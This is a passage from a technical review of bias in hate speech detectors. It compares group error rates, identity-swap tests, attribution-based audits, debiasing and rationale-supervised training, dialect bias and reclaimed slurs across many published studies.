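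The remaining gap may be real, since its confidence interval (0.2 to 7.8 points) excludes zero, but with only 96 harmless templates, a handful of errors is enough to produce it. GLM is still wrong to flag reclaimed slurs, but those errors show how it handles one kind of language and are weak evidence of how it treats ordinary mentions of Black people.

MiniMax also wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 statements that quote or refer to hate in order to challenge it. These false positives were spread evenly across the target groups, so each group's excess error would be close to zero and comparing groups would not reveal the problem.

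#### How far the results extend

HateCheck's short, synthetic English sentences don't show how large the gaps would be on real posts, where hate is often implicit and comes with context. Wang and Song tested only one basic prompt and one definition, and all four models come from Chinese providers. Leading American models might have smaller gaps, or gaps for different groups.

Sending uncertain cases to human moderators probably wouldn't solve the problem either. The models were about as confident in their errors on one group as on another, so a confidence threshold wouldn't pick out the missed hate against women.

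### Group scores on different texts

Most published comparisons between groups use different texts for each group. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's moderation model, on HateBenchSet, a benchmark of 7,838 texts that older language models wrote about 34 groups. The scores are percentages.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
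| Religion | 94.7 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Origin | 93.4 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Disability | 89.4 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| Gender | 92.4 | 77.3 | 84.2 |
| Race | 87.7 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| Sexuality | 84.4 | 73.0 | 78.3 |

F1 also rises with the share of hateful texts, as in the earlier example of rare hate on Twitter, but that seems to explain only a small part of the gap here. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the benchmark with a similar method, and the share of hateful texts ranged from 38% to 53% across groups. If Llama Guard had the same recall and false-positive rate for every group, a difference of that size would change its F1 by only about 2 points. Its F1 differs by 11 points between religion and sexuality, and its recall, which doesn't depend on the share of hateful texts, differs by 12 points.

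Hateful texts about sexuality may be harder to recognize, so the model might not be treating the groups differently. The category averages also combine very different groups. Llama Guard's F1 was 92.8 for Christians, 73.8 for men and 63.5 for straight people, the lowest of any group. The low average for sexuality therefore doesn't mean that the model protects gay people worst. Some definitions, such as Dynamic's, exclude straight people and men, so part of the gap may be a disagreement about who counts as protected.

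Zhang and colleagues suggest that uneven training data contributes to such gaps. In HateXplain, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances, while the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%. A detector trained on this collection has very few examples of hate against some communities to learn from.

#### Two models on the same texts

Running a second model on the same texts helps show whether lower scores for some groups come from harder texts or from a biased model. Becker and colleagues did this when they checked whether GPT-5-mini could replace human annotators. On HateBenchSet, GPT-5-mini's F1 was highest for Christians (0.959), Mormons (0.955) and men (0.915), and lowest for Asian people (0.754), Black people (0.761) and non-binary people (0.771).

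Both models scored very well on texts about Christians and relatively badly on texts about Asian people, for whom Llama Guard's F1 was 80.2. This may be because the texts or labels for these groups differ in difficulty, although the models could also share a bias. Men, however, were among Llama Guard's worst groups and GPT-5-mini's best. Both models were tested on the same texts and human labels, so they must handle hostility to men differently.

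#### A threshold that fails one group

Becker and colleagues compared existing detectors and found that all but one had trouble with texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. One text that detectors wrongly flagged was by someone who said they were glad to be gay.

The original HateBench study showed no such problem, and the problem didn't appear when the researchers repeated their analysis with the original results. They therefore attribute it to the thresholds they had chosen, which maximized each detector's overall F1. A threshold that works best for a whole dataset can still flag far too many posts about one group if ordinary words for that group raise the detector's scores.

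The size of the problem is doubtful, however, because Perspective's 595 flags exceed the number of texts about any single group in either version of the benchmark. The figures may come from a collection of human-written posts that the study also used. They justify checking thresholds for each group, but they are not a reliable estimate of how often Perspective flags harmless posts about gay people.

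### Commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues compared group error rates and the results of identity swaps for five commercial services: Perspective and systems from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They ran more than five million queries between March and August 2024, and the services may have changed since then.

Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate written by a language model. Only half of those texts were toxic, so the service must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Overall, the moderation services tested often flagged harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled people.

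Hartmann and colleagues advise caution about such rates because the human labels may be biased and one group may have more borderline texts than another. In a manual review of a sample of errors, reviewers judged that 7% to 12% of the texts labelled hateful that the services had missed, depending on the service, weren't hateful. They were unsure about a further 12% to 18%.

The identity-swap test replaced words for marginalized groups with words for dominant ones, such as "white" for "Black", and compared the scores. It used about 25,700 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain posts. On harmless sentences, words for most marginalized groups raised the hate score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people and appeared in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, but the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05.

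Identity swaps also removed some of the apparent gaps. Google's service had very high false-positive rates for texts about Muslims, but swapping in words for Muslims without changing the rest of the sentence had no large effect on its scores. Other words that often appear in texts about Muslims may have caused the errors. Scores were often lower for Latino people than for white people.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Song, who found that most false-positive gaps shrank once the wording was held constant. One reason may be that the services return scores while the newer test used verdicts, and a higher score doesn't always cross the threshold. The type of model probably matters too. Many older classifiers learned from data in which the names of minorities appeared mostly in hateful posts. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain containing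 neutral words for marginalized groups were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the name itself as evidence of hate.

Evidence from general-purpose models supports this explanation. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on positive sentences about many groups, such as statements that a group's members are great people. When the sentences contained no slurs, most systems gave average hate scores below 0.02. Only Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1.

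### Models that draw the line in different places

The main experiment by Fasching and Lelkes combined 125 group names with hostile phrases and calls to action to produce 958,500 sentences. Every group appeared in the same set of sentences, as in HateCheck's shared templates. The table shows the average hate scores that six of the systems gave to sentences about two of these groups.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" |
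|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 |

The systems come in a different order in the two columns, so they differ in more than how strict they are. OpenAI's service had the second-highest score for Christians and the lowest for "woke people". It seems to distinguish more sharply between a religion and a political label, which many definitions of hate speech would support. Whether a difference between two groups is an error therefore depends on whether the policy protects both.

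The score needed for a "yes" verdict can also differ by target group. The OpenAI and Mistral moderation services each appeared to use the same threshold for every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI and 0.63 for Mistral. The general-purpose models gave both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and their verdicts changed to "yes" at different scores for different groups. An operator who compares only the scores could miss unequal treatment in the verdicts.

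The average scores for broader categories are hard to compare because the categories contain different proportions of slurs. Sexual orientation had the highest average score (0.82), above religion (0.74) and education (0.56), but five of its eight names are slurs, compared with one of thirteen for religion. Its higher average may therefore reflect the choice of words more than a stronger response to hate based on sexual orientation.

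All the models in this experiment are now old. Their disagreement was probably not caused by the wording of the prompt. In a separate check with ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, each general-purpose model answered very consistently, but the models still disagreed with each other. A platform that replaces one detector with another may therefore change which communities it protects, even if its written policy and overall accuracy stay the same.

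#### Separating strictness from the target group

*Rating the Raters* uses Rasch measurement, a statistical method from educational testing, to separate a model's general strictness from its response to particular groups. An exam board might use the same method to find out whether an essay got a low mark because it was weak or because the examiner was harsh. In the paper, the raters are language models that answer the ten survey questions about each comment.

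For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the method estimates the odds that a rater picks the more hateful one:

log odds = *hatefulness of the comment* − *difficulty of the question* − *severity of the rater* − *threshold for the answer* − *adjustment for the target group*

In this equation, a rater with high *severity* needs more evidence before giving a hateful rating, and so flags fewer comments. Human ratings fix the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question, so the models can be placed on the same scale as people.

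All nine main models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had lower severity than the median human rater, meaning they gave hateful ratings more readily. They were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but less likely than expected to rate it as dehumanizing a group or calling for genocide. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to give hateful ratings less readily (the correlation between capability and severity was 0.52).

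The last term in the equation shows whether a rater changes its standard for a particular group. If a model is otherwise equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, an odds ratio of 1.5 for comments about gay people lowers its probability of choosing the more hateful answer from 50% to 40%.

In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, the target group made a statistically significant difference to how readily the model rated comments as hateful. All nine models rated comments as hateful more readily when they targeted Muslims, and most did so when they targeted Jewish people. The models were generally less ready to do so when comments targeted gay people. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally gave this rating less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

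These adjustments come from 5,990 real comments, so they are closer to everyday use than template results. But the comments about each group differ, and the models are compared against human ratings. If people rate hostility towards Muslims too leniently, a model that judges every group equally would appear to flag it too readily. The adjustments show that the models and the human raters respond differently to particular groups, but not which of them is unfair.

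## Using word-level explanations to find and reduce bias

*Attribution* methods score how much each word in a post contributed to a detector's verdict. Identity swaps can't measure this, though they can show that a detector treats two groups differently. If a detector flags a harmless post and nearly all of the attribution falls on "Muslim" or "gay", the group's name probably caused the error. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) points out that detectors that treat such words as signs of toxicity penalize neutral and even anti-racist posts.

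### Scoring each word

The simplest attribution method is *occlusion*, which removes one word, runs the detector again and compares the scores. In an invented example, a detector flags posts that score above 0.50 and gives 0.62 to "My gay neighbours baked us a cake". Occlusion would measure how much that score changes when each word is removed.

| Word removed | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
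| gay | 0.08 | 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54 |
| neighbours | 0.66 | 0.62 − 0.66 = −0.04 |
| baked | 0.67 | 0.62 − 0.67 = −0.05 |
| cake | 0.65 | 0.62 − 0.65 = −0.03 |

Without "gay", the post would score far below the threshold. The other words have small negative attributions, so they slightly lowered the score.

A high attribution on an identity word isn't always a sign of bias. In "Gay people are vermin", removing "gay" should lower a hate speech score, because "People are vermin" attacks no protected group. Replacing the identity word with another can help show whether the attribution reflects bias. If the detector gives "Straight people are vermin" the same score, it relies on the group's name but treats both groups alike.

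Occlusion needs a separate run of the model for every word. *Gradient-based* methods instead calculate how much the model's score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network does this for every word. A common variant multiplies the gradient by those numbers (*input × gradient*). Another, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each word is represented by hundreds of numbers, so the method must combine their results into one score per word. The mean keeps the sign, but positive and negative values can cancel out. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, measures only the size of the effect.

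### Finding biased predictions

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues ran the first large quantitative test of whether attributions help with fairness in hate speech detection. They tested whether attributions can identify biased predictions, select the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training.

The researchers trained two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and prompted three language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They also tested versions of these models that already used a debiasing method. The comments mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs for these groups, since a slur can be good evidence of toxicity. The comments came from Civil Comments and the dataset of Jigsaw's 2019 competition. These datasets are related, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation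 than agreement between independent datasets would be.

The study compares 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. For each prediction, the researchers took the largest attribution on any identity word, ignoring its sign, and called it the model's *reliance* on that word. They then measured how strongly reliance correlated with individual unfairness, the change in the model's score after an identity swap. These are the correlations for comments about race (1 is a perfect correlation).

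| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

*Attention* here means the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. It worked well for BERT but badly for Qwen, so an operator can't assume that a method that works for one kind of model will work for another. Averaging the gradients made them almost useless for both models.

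Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect bias effectively. That is convincing for BERT, but Qwen's correlation of 0.32 is modest. Attributions look more useful for Qwen in a simpler test. When the researchers split its 4,000 predictions about race into halves by gradient attribution, an identity swap changed the score by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high half and only 0.09 in the low half. An auditor could therefore skip the low half and miss almost none of the unfairness. This may be partly because both the gradient and the effect of a swap are tiny when a model is nearly certain.

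The most faithful attributions weren't the best at finding bias. One standard test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the prediction's probability falls. DecompX was the most faithful method for BERT on this test, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The size-only version of occlusion did very badly on the test but had the highest correlation. The test covers every word in the comment, whereas a bias audit needs accurate scores only for the identity words.

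The method also worked nearly as well with an incomplete word list, which is encouraging because no list can cover every way of referring to a group. The researchers measured gender bias with 222 words per gender but gave the attribution methods only a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her".

People can also use attributions to look for bias. In a small study, six annotators saw 48 predictions with highlighted words and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 when the highlights came from size-only occlusion, but at 0.12 when they came from input × gradient with the L2 norm. The annotators had rated the L2 highlights the easiest to interpret, so an auditor's preference is a poor guide to which explanation helps detect bias.

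#### Asking a language model whether it was biased

A simpler way to audit a language model would be to ask it about its own bias. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced each of its 4,000 predictions. It said yes for only 86. An identity swap changed the scores of those 86 by 0.07 points on average, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so the predictions it flagged were among its least biased.

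They also asked Qwen to list the five words that most influenced each answer, and counted an answer as biased if the list contained an identity word. This worked better: the average change was 3.55 points for the flagged answers and 1.49 for the others. The gradient scores still separated the two groups much better.

A larger judge helped somewhat. When asked about bias directly, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged 399 of Qwen's predictions, which had an average change of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. But the top half by gradient attribution had an even higher average, although it contained five times as many predictions. Both judges are now old, and a leading current model might do better. Gradients would still have the advantage of coming from the calculation that produced the verdict, while a judge has to infer the cause from the text.

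#### Choosing the fairest model

An operator with several candidate detectors might pick the one that relies least on identity words. To test this approach, Wang and colleagues ranked the ordinary and debiased versions of each model by their average reliance on these words, measured on a validation set, and compared the ranking with unfairness on the test set.

No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of running identity swaps on the validation set and choosing the model whose output changed least. For the language models, that approach ranked the versions perfectly. Attributions also often take more computation, so there is little reason to use them to choose a model.

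Attribution scores can be useful for detecting bias within one model but unreliable for comparing models, because training a model to reduce bias also changes its scores. A reliance score of 0.2 may be high for one version of a model and low for another.

### Training a detector to rely less on identity words

Developers can also use attributions to change the detector. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty for relying on identity words to the usual training objective:

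L = L_task + α Σ φ(*w*)²

L_task measures classification errors, φ(*w*) is the attribution of identity word *w*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the words in a post that are on a list of 25 identity words.

To calculate φ, they used a variant of occlusion called *sampling and occlusion*. A language model repeatedly replaces the words around the identity word with other plausible words, and φ is the average effect of masking the identity word across these versions. The penalty therefore targets what "Muslim" contributes regardless of context, so the classifier can still learn that certain combinations of "Muslim" and other words are hateful.

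Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab and tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the identity words. They assumed that the articles had no hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every article the model flagged would be a false alarm. The results are averages of ten training runs.

| Method | Hate F1 on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
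|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.68 | 22% |
| Identity words deleted from all texts | 0.63 | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 0.67 | 10% |

Deleting the identity words more than halved the false alarms but lowered recall on Gab from 67% to 60%, because hate speech often can't be recognized without knowing who is being attacked. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms by as much, and recall was 69%, although precision fell. With a plain occlusion penalty, which doesn't vary the surrounding words, F1 fell to 0.64.

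#### More measures of fairness

The news articles test only one kind of error. Wang and colleagues trained models with the same kind of penalty, L = L_task + α L_debias, and measured gaps in accuracy, false positives and misses, as well as the effect of identity swaps. They chose α by balancing accuracy against the fairness measure they wanted to improve. They report that training with the penalty consistently and substantially reduced the gap in misses for race, gender and religion. It also reduced the gap in accuracy for gender and the effect of identity swaps for race, usually with little loss of accuracy.

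Measuring only missed toxic comments can hide a growing gap in false positives. With a penalty based on integrated gradients, the difference between BERT's miss rates for toxic comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, and accuracy fell by only 1 point. But the difference in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even when the researchers chose α to keep that difference small.

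Combining the penalty with changes to the training data reduced the effect of identity swaps further. When the researchers added copies of the comments with the groups swapped, BERT's average change for race was 0.55 points. Adding an input × gradient penalty lowered it to 0.21 with the L2 version and 0.001 with another. The comparison includes no accuracy scores, which are needed to interpret the near-zero figure because a classifier that gave every comment the same score would also be unaffected by swaps.

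For a prompted model, an operator can instead add an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. On Civil Comments, this lowered Qwen3-4B's disparity in false positives between the three religions from 21 to 5 points. On the Jigsaw data, it lowered that disparity from 17 to 3 points, but the disparity in missed toxic comments rose from 6 to 27 points. The Jigsaw test had only 200 comments per religion, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the instruction may have made the model less likely to flag comments about some religions, even toxic ones.

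### Whether the penalty only hides the bias

A model trained to give identity words low attributions might stop relying on them, or it might reach the same verdicts in another way, for example by relying on "mosque" instead of "Muslim". An auditor would then see low scores on the listed words and wrongly conclude that the model was fair. Wang and colleagues cite three studies from 2020, led by Dimanov, Slack and Pruthi, as evidence that training can conceal a model's use of sensitive features in this way.

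To see whether this had happened, they repeated their search for biased predictions on BERT classifiers trained with a penalty against racial bias. Occlusion and most methods using the L2 norm identified the remaining biased predictions about as well as before. Attention-based explanations became much worse at identifying them, especially when the penalty also used attention. Integrated gradients also became somewhat less useful after training with gradient-based penalties.

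The objection therefore holds for some explanations. A developer who uses attention in the penalty shouldn't also use it to check the result. Occlusion is a more reliable check because it measures how the score changes when the word is removed.

Wang and colleagues think they reached a different conclusion from Dimanov's team because the earlier work looked only at the size of attributions. A penalty can shrink all the attributions on identity words while the largest remaining ones still mark the most biased predictions. However, Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers to be fairer and chose α for that purpose. A developer deliberately trying to deceive an auditor would be a harder test, and they acknowledge that their findings may not hold under such manipulation. Identity swaps are a useful second check because they measure unfairness without using attributions.

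### Training attention on the words people marked

Instead of penalizing certain words, developers can train a model to concentrate on the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did this with BERT and called the method Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). For hateful and offensive posts with a rationale, the training objective is

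L = L_task + α × (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *a*ᵢ is the share of attention on token *i*, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the annotators marked it and 0 if they didn't. Suppose a five-word post has two marked words, which get 40% and 30% of the model's attention, while the other three words get 10% each. The average squared difference is then (0.36 + 0.49 + 3 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.176. The minimum for this post is 0.10, when each marked word gets half the attention. It can't be zero because the shares of attention add up to 1 and the marks add up to 2. For harmless posts, only L_task applies.

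This method can conflict with the penalty on identity words. For a hateful post that compared refugees to rabid foxes, the annotators' rationale included "refugees". SRA trains the model to attend to that word, while the penalty would reduce its influence if "refugees" were on the list of identity words. With SRA, the probability of the correct label, hate speech, rose from 7% to 39%, but the model still classified the post as merely offensive.

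The table compares SRA with ordinary BERT and two earlier methods that also use rationales. Overlap is the share of posts where the model's highlighted words and the annotators' match by more than half. The last three columns are AUC scores combined across target groups. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic post above a random normal one. In the first of these columns, both posts mention the group. In the second, only the normal post does, so a low score suggests false alarms. In the third, only the toxic post does, so a low score suggests missed toxic posts.

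| Method | Macro-F1 | Overlap | Both mention the group | Only the normal post does | Only the toxic post does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| HateXplain's attention training | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.699 | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| SRA | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

The words SRA identifies match the annotators' far more often, but the two earlier methods score better on most of the fairness measures. Masked rationale prediction, which first trains the model to guess hidden parts of the annotators' rationales, does better on all three fairness measures.

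Rationale supervision seems to add little to SRA's strong result on misses, although Eilertsen and colleagues credit it for that result. When they tested different values of α, the score was already 0.817 at 0, where there is no supervision, and 0.819 at their chosen value of 10. The other two fairness scores also moved by less than half a point. SRA's advantage over ordinary BERT in the table must come mainly from other differences in how the two teams trained or tested their models.

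SRA supervises one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the model may match the annotators in that head while classifying text much as before. The overlap score can also be misleading. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, retrained SRA on randomly sampled words and got an overlap of 0.56 on HateXplain, compared with 0.54 for the words that most annotators had marked. Macro-F1 fell by only 2 points. On Portuguese comments, random words did much worse, with an overlap of 0.37 compared with 0.72. Annotators also agree only moderately about which words matter, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, so there is often no single correct rationale for a model to learn.

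#### Hindi and Telugu

Human rationales may be more valuable for languages that models know less well. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) had annotators mark the words that made a text hateful, across 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English texts. One Hindi comment told offended readers that dogs may bark. Three language models found the word for dogs but missed the verb and the idiom for taking offence.

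Their training has two stages. The classifier first learns to attend to the words people marked, then to the words its own attribution method ranks highest. That method compares the model's output for the whole post with its output for single words, pairs and triples. The published formula runs the model on each phrase alone, so a word hateful enough to produce the same output as the whole post would score zero. The paper calls the difference a "drop", which suggests that the program may instead remove the phrase from the post.

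These are the macro-F1 scores for the classifier used in each language.

| Language | Labels only | With human rationales | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.885 |
| Hindi | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.862 |
| English | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.851 |

Human rationales raised the score by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and the second stage added just over 1 point. The final explanation also includes words chosen by Llama 3.1, which improves its match with the annotators' words but does not affect the verdict. Rehman and colleagues report no scores by target group, so the gains could be uneven across communities.

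#### Moral rationales

In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) used words that expressed a moral judgment, for example about harm, cheating or betrayal, as a different kind of rationale. Experts marked these words in 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians' accounts. The researchers hoped that moral judgments would carry over between cultures better than lists of insulting words.

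Training a Portuguese BERT on these rationales raised macro-F1 from 0.903 to 0.911 and overlap with the experts' words from 0.76 to 0.84. All three fairness scores fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable and acknowledge that a closer match with human rationales doesn't consistently make a model fairer.

They also tested prompts that asked for moral reasoning, but including an ordinary definition of hate speech helped more. The definition raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.82 to 0.90, and also asking for moral categories and rationales lowered it by about 1 point. For GPT-4o mini, the definition raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.89, and the moral questions added less than half a point.

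If training on human rationales doesn't make a model fair, developers can train for fairness as well. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) combines rationale supervision with *adversarial debiasing*, which trains the model to remove information about demographic groups from its internal representation of a text. It reports smaller differences between groups in explanation quality, and finds that this improvement depends on training for it explicitly, since a more accurate model doesn't automatically explain its verdicts equally well for every group.

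### Models that reason before answering

Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models and step-by-step prompts because attributions then fell mainly on the reasoning rather than the post. Suppose a model reads "My gay neighbours baked us a cake", writes "This post singles out a minority", and then flags the post. An attribution for the verdict would mostly credit the model's own sentence. The word "gay" may have caused that sentence, but checking this would require a second attribution, from the sentence back to the post.

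Gradient and attention methods also need access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial services generally don't provide. Identity swaps need only the model's verdict, so Wang and Song could use them on four commercial models. For a reasoning model, an auditor can swap the group, let the model reason again from the beginning, and repeat the test several times to separate the effect of the group from random variation in the reasoning.

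## Author identity, dialect and reclaimed slurs

Swapping the group a post is about can't reveal errors that depend on who wrote the post. Suppose someone comments on a photo of a gay couple, "Look at you two", followed by an anti-gay slur. The comment may be affectionate if it comes from a gay friend, but it is abuse if it comes from a hostile stranger. A detector that receives only the words must classify it the same way in both cases.

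*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of slur reclamation. In *pride reclamation*, a group adopts the word as a name it is proud of, and the word becomes an acceptable way to refer to the group. In *insular reclamation*, members use the word among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for them.

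A simple calculation shows how much a detector can lose by not knowing the author. For a given text,

P(hateful | text) = P(member | text) × P(hateful | text, member) + P(outsider | text) × P(hateful | text, outsider)

In an invented example, people post the same sentence 100 times. Members of the targeted group write 70 of the posts, of which 7 are hateful, and outsiders write 30, of which 27 are hateful. A text-only detector has to treat all 100 posts alike, so it makes the fewest mistakes by leaving them all up and missing the 34 hateful ones. A detector that also used the author's group membership could flag only the outsiders' posts and make 10 mistakes, 7 misses and 3 false alarms.

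The text often contains clues to the writer's identity. A writer who says "some of us" after a slur is probably claiming to belong to the group. But detectors have a poor record even on sentences written to make the friendly meaning clear. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that the four detectors in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of its harmless reclaimed slurs, although they classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. They attribute this to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

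### African American English

A detector can also penalize a dialect. African American English is common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. "I saw his ass yesterday" and "I saw him yesterday" are both harmless to speakers of the dialect, but in 2019 Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets. One classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. For the other, which labelled tweets as abusive, the corresponding figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. On tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, the first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label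 a Black author's tweet offensive as a white author's.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern with classifiers trained on five datasets. One classifier labelled 17.3% of tweets from likely speakers of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets from users of white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the gap could partly reflect real differences in how often each group's tweets contained offensive language. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets that contained the same keyword. The gap usually narrowed but persisted.

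Part of the bias came from the human labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. This fell to 33.1% when they also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if labels made without this information overstate how offensive these tweets are, some of the classifiers' "correct" flags were also mistakes, and the false-positive rates above are too low.

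Developers can reduce this bias without telling the detector who the author is. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to make a classifier rely less on signs of African American English. The classifier then wrongly flagged far fewer tweets in that dialect and detected hate speech nearly as well.

#### Newer models

The problem has persisted since the 2019 classifiers. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that on average it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher. Toxic-bert is a small trained classifier, so the result may not hold for large language models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does study large language models, but it examines their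 tendency to replace the dialect with standard English, not to flag it as toxic.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, in eleven languages. They measured whether each system ranks harmful texts above harmless ones that look similar, and compared the results with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

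One of the systems had its most false positives and its most false negatives in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues therefore warn against fixing false positives by making a detector less sensitive to a community's language. The community's members would have fewer posts removed but would lose protection, because much of the abuse aimed at them is in that language.

### Telling the model who wrote the post

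If the author's identity is missing, the obvious remedy is to add it to the prompt. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, using posts by gender-queer (transgender and non-binary) authors.

One study chose 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, each using a slur in a way that might be harmless. It replaced the slur with each of eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether each version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and if the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

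Some of this difference comes from the definition of harm. Most of its criteria, including using a slur in a pejorative way, apply only to outsiders. A member's post counts as harmful only if it makes someone reasonably fear injury or defends an oppressive system. The annotators still labelled some members' posts harmful because they used the slur against somebody else.

Dorn and colleagues gave three language models three kinds of prompt:

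- The *plain* prompt defined harm, explained what a member and an outsider are, and asked for a harm score between 0 and 1.
- The *identity* prompt added one sentence before the post, saying that a member (or an outsider) had written it.
- The *identity and reasoning* prompt also included four solved examples, each with the author's group, a post, an explanation and a score.

One solved example is about a customer who didn't want to pay for her coffee because a trans person was serving her. It is scored 0, with the explanation that the author is trans and is describing an incident, and that it isn't harmful for a trans person to talk about being called a slur.

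The table shows F1 for harmful posts.

| Author | Model | Plain | Identity | Identity and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Outsider | GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

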